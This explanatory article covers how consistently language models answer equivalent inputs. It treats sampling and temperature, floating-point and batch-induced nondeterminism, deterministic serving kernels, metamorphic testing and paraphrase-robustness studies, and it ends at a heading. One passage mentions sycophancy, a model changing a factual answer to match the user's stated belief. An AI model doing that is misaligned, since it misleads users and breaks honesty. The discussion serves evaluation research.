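# Consistency of AI code generation and language model answers across equivalent inputs

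## Equivalent inputs, consistent outputs and how they are compared

Large language models take text as input and produce text as output, including answers to questions, document summaries and, increasingly, software. Users may make the same request in formal language, with a typing mistake, or in exactly the same words as someone else. Inputs are equivalent when they ask for the same thing, so that the same answer or program behaviour is correct for all of them. A model is consistent to the extent that its outputs for equivalent inputs agree in meaning or behaviour, whether or not they are correct.

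Most ordinary software gives consistent outputs for equivalent inputs without any special effort from its developers. A pocket calculator gives 56 for both 7 × 8 and 8 × 7, every time. Language models are often inconsistent. Researchers disagree somewhat about how often, partly because they have made different choices about which inputs to treat as equivalent and which outputs to treat as the same.

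### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. It uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, giving higher scores to more likely continuations. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

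Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula for the conversion. If yᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73%. At T = 2 this falls to 62%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 88%. A low temperature favours the front runner and a high one evens out the field.

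Sampling means picking the next token by a weighted random draw from these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but small rounding differences in the arithmetic can still change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal probabilities. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single change near the start can alter the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding is also not always available. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let the user set the temperature.

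### Four kinds of equivalent input

The simplest case is sending the same request twice. The two inputs are the same string of characters, so nobody has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Any difference between the outputs is repeat-run variation. This variation matters for every harder case, because a reworded question that gets a different answer might have got one even if it had not been reworded.

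A paraphrase changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning. The person who designed the test, a panel of annotators or, quite often, another language model that wrote the paraphrase must decide whether the meaning survived. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, contrast this with arithmetic, where x² = (−x)² holds exactly for a program that squares numbers. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" call for the same answer, but if the task is to score how positive a film review is, replacing "great" with "superb" may properly raise the score. Equivalence therefore depends on the task as well as on the two texts.

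Automatic rewording adds its own errors. In the study by Cho and colleagues, one input change misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. They manually checked more than 900 apparent failures and found that 62% were real errors by the model. Faulty input changes were the most common cause of false alarms. The models they tested (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) are old by now, but garbled inputs are a problem when testing any model.

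Equivalence is easier to establish for programs. A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers that use such transformations to test models that work on code. Typical transformations rename a variable or replace a "for" loop with a "while" loop. These equivalences can be proved because the definition of a programming language fixes what each construct does. For example, renaming a variable leaves every step of the execution the same apart from the name, provided the new name clashes with no other and the program never inspects its own names.

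The proof holds only under certain conditions, which a badly written tool can violate. In C, a "continue" statement inside a "for" loop skips the rest of the loop body but still advances the counter. If a tool rewrites the loop as a "while" loop with the increment at the end of the body, "continue" skips the increment too, and the program may never stop. Whether two inputs are equivalent also depends on the task. Renaming "total_price" to "x1" cannot add or remove a bug, so a model that looks for bugs should return the same verdict, but a model that has to explain the code to a newcomer loses a useful clue.

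The hardest case is a request with an irrelevant detail added. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a user who mentions what they believe the answer to be. The correct answer to a factual question does not depend on the asker's opinion, and a model whose answer changes with that opinion is being sycophantic. They write the requirement as an invariance, f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x, where f is the model and g is the change to the input. This assumes that g is harmless. The two requests contain different information, so someone has to decide whether the added information should affect the output. A user's opinion about the capital of Australia clearly should not, but a patient's age in a request for medical advice should. Neither a comparison of the texts nor a proof can settle this, because the dispute is over what a good answer should depend on.

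### When two outputs count as the same

The strictest standard of consistency is identical text. Atil and colleagues sent the questions of eight multiple-choice tasks to five models ten times each at temperature 0. They counted how often all ten replies matched character for character, and how often all ten chose the same option. On a task that involved picking the humorous alteration of a band or film title, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 95.2% of the 250 questions, but its replies matched character for character for none of them. Even by the looser standard, its ten replies to college mathematics questions agreed only half the time. The models date from 2024 and these percentages are out of date, but anyone who reports a consistency figure still has to state which standard it uses.

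Comparing answers instead of text requires a way to recognise an answer, and a poor one can make a model look inconsistent when it isn't. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded instructions. One conventional scoring method checks which answer option the model rates as most probable. With this method, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instruction, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation dropped to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether Gemma-2's written replies matched the correct answer. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge model. Because one method uses probabilities and the other uses written replies, the gap does not prove that the larger spread wasn't real, but a user reading the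 replies would have seen very little of it.

It is sensible to compare programs by their behaviour, treating two as equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Their text is a poor guide, because programs with hardly a line in common can compute the same thing, while a one-character difference can change the result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, using BLEU, a score that measures how many short word sequences two texts have in common. Programs that behaved differently from the reference solution often scored higher than programs that behaved the same.

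No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program finishes or runs forever on a given input. For any program P and input, one could write a program Q that runs P on that input, discards the result and prints 0. Q is equivalent to a program that only prints 0 exactly when P finishes, so testing their equivalence would settle whether P finishes. But the halting problem has no general solution. If a method H solved it, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program would finish when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When run on its own text, D would finish exactly if it did not finish, which is a contradiction.

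The result is about all programs at once, so equivalence can still be proved in particular cases, such as renamed variables. But two programs that a model wrote separately for the same task have no such proof, so in practice people run a test suite, which is a set of inputs with their expected outputs. A single input on which the programs disagree shows that they differ, but programs that agree on every test may still differ on an input nobody has tried. HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written programming problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended version with 80 times as many tests, on which the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt fell by as much as 19.3%. Some programs that had been counted as correct, and therefore as equivalent to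 the reference, failed the added tests.

Results on such problems usually come as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the whole test suite. To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n of programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%.

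A high pass@k does not mean that a model's outputs are consistent. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. That gain comes entirely from differences between attempts, because if all hundred programs behaved alike, they would pass or fail together and the two figures would be equal. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

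### Consistency, correctness and robustness

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in two wordings.

| | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–8 | Questions 9–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Second wording | wrong | right | right | 80% |

The accuracy is the same for both wordings, yet four questions flip, meaning that the answer changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Since the model gets two questions wrong under each wording, there could have been zero, two or four flips, depending on how many questions it gets wrong both times. Accuracy would be the same in each case. Counting flips can also understate inconsistency, because a question that gets two different wrong answers does not flip.

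Real data show a milder form of the pattern in this table. Hua and colleagues had annotators grade replies to the same questions under all 12 instructions. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, and for 52% in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They take this as evidence that wording has little effect, which is reasonable for average scores. Wording is more of a concern for a person who asks one question in one way, because the verdict on roughly a quarter of the questions varied with the instruction or with any run-to-run randomness that remained under greedy decoding. The GPT-5 experiment in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* shows a similar pattern without any rewording. Three runs of the same task each had a success rate close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

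Correctness is agreement with the right answer or the intended behaviour. A model that is always correct on questions with a single right answer is also consistent, but a consistent model can still give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change. Measured by average accuracy, the model in the table is perfectly robust to rewording, even though it is inconsistent on four questions out of ten. Robustness is also a broader concept than consistency, because the change need not preserve meaning. If half the sentences of a document are deleted, we shouldn't expect the same summary as before, but we can still measure how much worse the summary gets.

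### Testing without a known answer

When equivalent questions with one right answer get two different answers, at least one of the two is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the right answer. Software engineers were using this idea long before language models existed. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a test suite or a reference answer, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. The result is very hard to check in a large network, but the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare the distances. The paper's sample program contained a faulty line and gave a distance of 34 for one route, which looked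 plausible. Running the program on the reversed route, and on the route split into two legs, exposed the fault.

Such a rule is now called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies that Chen co-wrote, defines it as a property that must hold across two or more inputs and their outputs if the program is correct. The tester derives a follow-up input from a source input and compares the outputs. A relation can reveal errors but can't prove there are none. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for a correct sine program, but also for a broken one that returns 0 for every angle.

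Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the method to language processing with a set of tests called CheckList. Its invariance tests change a detail of the input that should not affect the output, then check whether the output changes, so the inputs do not need labels. One test replaced place names in tweets addressed to airlines, such as Cuba with Canada, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Three commercial sentiment-analysis products failed on between 7.0% and 20.8% of these tests. When two neighbouring letters were swapped instead, they failed on 5.6% to 10.4%.

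Cho and colleagues later ran 36 relations on language models in about 560,000 tests, and 18% ended in a violation. Their questions came from labelled collections, so they could also check whether the answers were correct. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's answer to the source input was wrong. How far to trust a violation depends heavily on the relation and the task. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool behind these tests, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%.

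Chance also affects whether a test fails. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test until each had ten runs. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, because most violations recur more often than not. But after a single failed run, there is still a fair chance that the same two inputs would pass on the next one.

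## One request sent a thousand times: rounding and server load

In theory, greedy decoding (temperature 0) gives the same text every time. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba. The model returned 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

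All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. That split produces only two groups, so the texts must have diverged many more times before reaching their full length of 1,000 tokens.

### Why the order of addition matters

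Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact value of the bracket has 22 digits. The format keeps only about 16, so rounding removes the 0.1 and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

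Language models mostly run in a much coarser format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. A large model does billions of multiplications and additions for every token.

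### How other people's requests change the order

A server rarely works on one request at a time. The chips that run language models, called GPUs, have many processing cores, and a single request would leave most of them idle. So the server groups the requests in progress into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. The batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish.

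*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how server load affects a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two cores. If the request is alone, the software splits the sum so that both cores have work. One core computes a + b, the other c + d, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If three more requests join the batch, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, so one core adds the four numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding may differ between the two cases, even though the other users' numbers never enter the sum.

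The difference is usually far too small to matter, except when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup. On another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked it instead.

Near-ties are rare at any one token, but a long text has many tokens where one can occur. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of a reply commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no further tokens before differing again.

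Not every change in load affects the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes groups of batch sizes that all give the same result because the software adds numbers in the same order for each.

A more common explanation, that a GPU adds up the results of parallel threads in whatever order they finish, is true of some GPU programs but not normally of the ones that compute a model's next token. Those normally combine partial results in a fixed order, no matter which thread finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation that also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. It then multiplied only the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, and the result differed from the first row of the full product by up to 1,669,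 in sums of 4,096 products of up to a million each. Running the script again gave the same difference.

A server that receives the same requests in the same batches will therefore return the same outputs. The outputs look random only to users, who can't control how many other people are using the server. Handling every request alone would remove the variation but waste most of the hardware's capacity. Other kinds of chip have the same problem, because their software can also change the order of addition when the batch size changes.

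### Keeping the order fixed

Engineers call a GPU program for a single operation a kernel. A kernel F is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result in any batch. If request i in a batch X of size n is identical to request j in a batch X′ of size m, then

Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a standard model that add up many numbers.

The simplest operation is normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The kernel adds up the squares of all the numbers in the list. The batch-invariant version always gives each list to a single core. If there are fewer lists than cores, some cores do nothing, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

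In matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. Standard software splits these sums between cores when the batch is small, and may switch to hardware instructions that add in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses one configuration for all batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab found that this reduced speed by about 20% compared with Nvidia's own library. Gond and colleagues timed the same kernels on a matrix shape from Llama 3.1 8B and found a 63% reduction.

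Attention combines the current token with information about all earlier ones. It is the hardest of the three operations, because the order of addition can also depend on whether the server processes a long prompt all at once or in pieces. Standard kernels divide the earlier tokens evenly among the cores that need work. With 1,000 earlier tokens, four cores get 250 each, but five cores get 200 each. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

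With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

### What servers and providers offer

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now have a deterministic mode that the operator must switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for the feature, still labels it as beta. At first it needed recent Nvidia chips, according to an earlier version of the page from vLLM, but it now also runs on older Nvidia chips and on some from AMD and Intel.

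LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests with 50 trials each on Qwen3-8B. The normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one output for every prompt. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with two of the three attention libraries, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0, where the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, and the same request with the same seed gives the same text.

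Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs more strictly in *Vosti*. They ran the same text under two serving conditions that differed, for example, in batch size or in whether the prompt was read in pieces, and checked whether the scores of all possible next tokens matched to the last bit. FA3 and Triton in the table are attention libraries.

| Serving mode | Llama 3.1 8B: matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B: matches out of 784 |
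|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, normal | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |

A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a token, so these figures don't mean that Gemma users would see different texts most of the time. vLLM also doesn't list Gemma 3 among the models on which it has tested its mode. But an operator who turns on a "deterministic" setting should check that it works with their own model and attention library. Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving program, with a machine-checked proof that it is deterministic under stated assumptions. It passed all 784 comparisons on both models, but it runs on only one GPU, and large models need several.

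Measurements of how much deterministic kernels slow generation vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 931 tokens per second when serving 11 requests at once. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels raised the time for one token step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

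Both groups propose ways to keep the fast kernels. Most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch as long as the batch size doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, which brought the step down to 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text quickly, then recompute short stretches in a batch of fixed size and discard any text that doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

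The slowdown from making output consistent may be shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company's models, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout with "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026) describes a method for multi-GPU servers that it claims is nearly as fast as the normal mode. Both claims come from the developers themselves.

Training is one reason for this investment. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the model from them, and rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. In one run by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through. It did not collapse when the two programs' calculations matched bit for bit, or when the company corrected for the mismatch statistically.

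Commercial providers give their customers weaker assurances. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort" and says that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a code identifying the server configuration all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* points out that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one.

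### Number formats, GPU counts and reasoning models

Researchers trying to reproduce a published score may have different hardware as well as a different server load. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They ran each setup in three number formats: 16-bit BF16, the more precise 16-bit FP16, and 32-bit FP32.

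The largest differences came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before its answer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, so the best and worst setups must have been at least 17 points apart. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero. The small size of the test exaggerates the effect, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its replies differed somewhere between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

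Length is part of the reason. A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in these chains often have nearly equal probabilities. In BF16, the length of the reasoning model's replies to the competition problems had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with 211 for an ordinary model of similar size.

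Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two also tended to increase the variation, probably because it allows more orders of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2026 conference paper, describes kernels that give identical results for any number of GPUs. FP32 reduces the variation without new kernels but doubles the memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the model in 16 bits and convert each part to 32 bits just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

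### Programs that pass on one run and fail on the next

Programmers care more about whether a program still works than whether its text changes. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each model tried every problem five times with each of two prompt templates, producing 16,000 programs. Nearly all the models ran at temperature 0.3, so most of the variation probably comes from deliberate random sampling rather than rounding.

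The study compares the share of all runs that pass the tests with the share of problems that a model solves on all five runs. With the longer template, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on 53.8% of its runs but solved only 36% of the problems every time. This gap of 17.8 percentage points was the largest in the study. At least 23 of the 100 problems must have passed on some runs and failed on others, because each such problem adds at most 0.8 points to the gap, which happens when it passes on four of the five runs.

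The pass rate accurately estimates how often a single attempt works, but it overstates how many problems a user can count on the model to solve without a retry. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will solve it five times in a row only 33% of the time. As a tester adds runs, the share of problems solved in every run can fall but not rise.

The gap was small for models that nearly always passed or nearly always failed on a given problem. Qwen-Turbo's gap was 2.4 points, although it passed only 34.4% of its runs. Once Zhou and colleagues allowed for accuracy, they found no systematic difference in gap size between the four reasoning models and the others, but four models are too few for a firm conclusion.

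They also report that the two measures can rank models differently. With the longer template, GPT-4.1 had a higher pass rate than GPT-4.1-mini (59.6% against 58.4%) but a lower all-five share (47.5% against 50%). This is weak evidence for two reasons. A share of 100 problems can't be 47.5%, so there must be an error or some missing data. Also, with the shorter template, the two models had equal pass rates and GPT-4.1 had the higher all-five share.

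### Variation after an update

Even a fully deterministic server gives the same answer only while nothing in it changes. Qin and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes of hardware, compiler version or number format. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. These updates affect rounding, and customers can detect them because the configuration code changes. A new model version also changes the learned parameters, so answers can change even where there was no near-tie.

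Zhou and colleagues list the exact name and access date of every model they used, and warn that providers may have changed something without changing the name. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 includes a date, but gpt-4.1 does not. To measure the effect of an update, a tester needs several runs from before it and several from after, and may not be able to collect the earlier runs once the provider has withdrawn the old version.

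### Why rewording experiments need repeated runs

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest. Two runs of the same wording will then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If a paraphrase lowers the share of "yes" answers to 60%, two runs of the paraphrase will disagree 48% of the time, and one run of each wording will disagree 44% of the time. Repeated runs of the same wording already disagree 40% of the time, averaged over the two wordings, so the paraphrase adds only 4 points. A tester who runs each wording only once may blame the full 44% on the change in wording.

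In general, let pₐ be the probability of answer a under the first wording and qₐ its probability under the second. The rate of disagreement between wordings, minus the average rate within them, is

½ Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²

The extra disagreement between two wordings is zero only if both give every answer the same probability. Because the differences are squared, a 20-point shift in the answers adds only 4 points of disagreement. To measure the shift itself, a tester should also compare how often each answer occurs under each wording.

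The two templates in the programming study asked for the same thing, but one gave more detailed instructions. The all-five share differed between them by 6 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by at most 4 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish any of these differences from chance. With 100 problems, their test had less than a 20% chance of detecting a real effect of 4 points, so the wording may have had an effect that five runs per problem were too few to show.

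The baseline variation can be close to zero. The Feynman texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a one-word answer at temperature 0 will seldom vary. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives its output more chances to diverge. The tester therefore has to measure the baseline for the model and settings being tested. It also helps to alternate the repeats with the rewordings, since otherwise heavy server load or an unannounced model update could be mistaken for an effect of wording.

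Batch-invariant kernels would reduce the baseline to zero at temperature 0, but they would not make the answers to different wordings agree. Qin and colleagues define determinism only for requests with identical prompts. Different wordings have different tokens, and the scores the model computes from them can differ by far more than a rounding error.

Deterministic serving can also hide how close a decision was. If "know" and "have" are almost tied, the server will pick the same one in all 1,000 runs, just as it would if that word were far more probable. A small change in the prompt's wording may then switch all 1,000 runs to the other word. Repeated runs at a higher temperature would reveal the near-tie, as would the token probabilities, if the provider shows them.

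## The same question in other words: thirteen models on four question sets

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured how often rewording a question changes a model's answer in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). They had a language model reword questions from four public test sets several times each, then gave all the wordings to 13 models. Average scores changed little, but results on individual questions changed often.

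Two of the test sets cover facts. SimpleQA has short questions about obscure facts (1,129 sampled), and TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a popular misconception (511 sampled). The other two cover mathematics, with school word problems in GSM8K (989 sampled) and competition problems in MATH-500 (152 sampled). Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Llama and Qwen models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

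### Making the paraphrases and grading the answers

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases under instructions to preserve the meaning. Each request included a hint about what to change, such as clause order, or a tone to adopt, such as formal, casual or polite.

The researchers discarded a paraphrase if it shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because it would hardly test rewording. GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether the two versions were interchangeable, and a smaller model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, checked that each version implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed all the checks.

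The models answered with greedy decoding. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four agreed, including both OpenAI models. For mathematics, the researchers compared the final answers after converting them to a common form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 counted as equal.

### Measures of agreement

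Suppose a model answers three questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | right | right | right | right | right | right |

The study's main measures then have these values:

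| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions that are right in the original wording | 2 of 3 |
| Average accuracy | Right answers across all wordings | 8 of 15 |
| Mismatch rate | Questions whose original result differs from the most common result | 1 of 3 |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Of the questions that are right in the original wording, those whose most common result is wrong | 1 of 2 |
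| Flip rate, wrong to right | Of the questions that are wrong in the original wording, those whose most common result is right | 0 of 1 |
| Conflicting labels | Questions with at least two different results | 2 of 3 |
| Correct on any wording | Questions with at least one right answer | 3 of 3 |
| Correct on all wordings | Questions with only right answers | 1 of 3 |

Question B has conflicting labels but no mismatch, because its one right answer is outnumbered by four wrong ones. As with repeated runs, the share of questions with conflicting labels and the share correct on all wordings depend on the number of attempts, so they can be compared between studies only if the studies use similar numbers of paraphrases.

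### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average accuracy across wordings was mostly within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across wordings. But the flip rates imply that about 45 of the 1,040 questions in this comparison went from right to wrong and about 46 went from wrong to right.

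The table shows TruthfulQA results in percent. "Thinking" marks a model running in reasoning mode.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Mismatch rate | Correct on any wording | Correct on all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 16.4 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 47.8 | 15.3 |
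| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 13.7 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 81.8 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

The highest mismatch rate in the main results was 23.3%, for the smallest Qwen3 model on MATH-500, where answers to 30 of 129 questions changed between right and wrong. The lowest was under 2%, for Qwen2.5 7B on SimpleQA, but that model declined to answer 97% of the questions. Small Qwen3 models had the highest shares of conflicting labels, at about 47% on three of the four test sets.

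On the factual sets, a mismatch doesn't always mean that correctness changed. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch on 89 of 385 TruthfulQA questions. The flip rates imply that 22 of these went from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, which is why its accuracy by most common result equaled its original accuracy. The other 45 changed between a wrong answer and no attempt. These changes still matter to users because a false answer can mislead them in a way that "I don't know" can't.

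Larger models were generally more consistent. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.1% for the largest. Thinking helped on mathematics, where long reasoning can correct arithmetic slips, and mostly helped on TruthfulQA. But on SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned, thinking raised the mismatch rate for four of the six Qwen3 sizes.

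The study's figures for conflicting labels on GSM8K are inconsistent. The main results give 15.1% for GPT-4.1. But according to the appendix, the model was correct on at least one wording for 96.5% of the questions and on all wordings for 70.0%, so 26.5% must have had both right and wrong answers. Another appendix table puts the all-wordings figure at 87.2%, which can't be right because the study also reports that two randomly chosen wordings disagree 8% of the time. With 87.2%, only 9.3% of questions would have mixed results, and two wordings of such a question disagree at most half the time, so the overall rate of disagreement could not exceed 4.7%. The true share of conflicting labels is therefore probably higher than the main results suggest.

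*RoParQ* is a multiple-choice test for the same problem. To build it, Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, had two models paraphrase each question and presented all three wordings with the answer options in eight different orders. For each wording, this gives an accuracy across the eight orders. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages it over all questions and converts it to a score:

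XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

Each extra point in the score halves the variation. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.27 (10 percentage points), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the ten models, 3.43 (9 percentage points).

Choi kept only the questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, about a third of the candidates, so these scores don't show how common inconsistency is. They are also weak evidence of correctness. Mistral 7B was more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics questions, but its accuracy was 34%, compared with 74% for Llama.

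### Does a model know what it answers only once?

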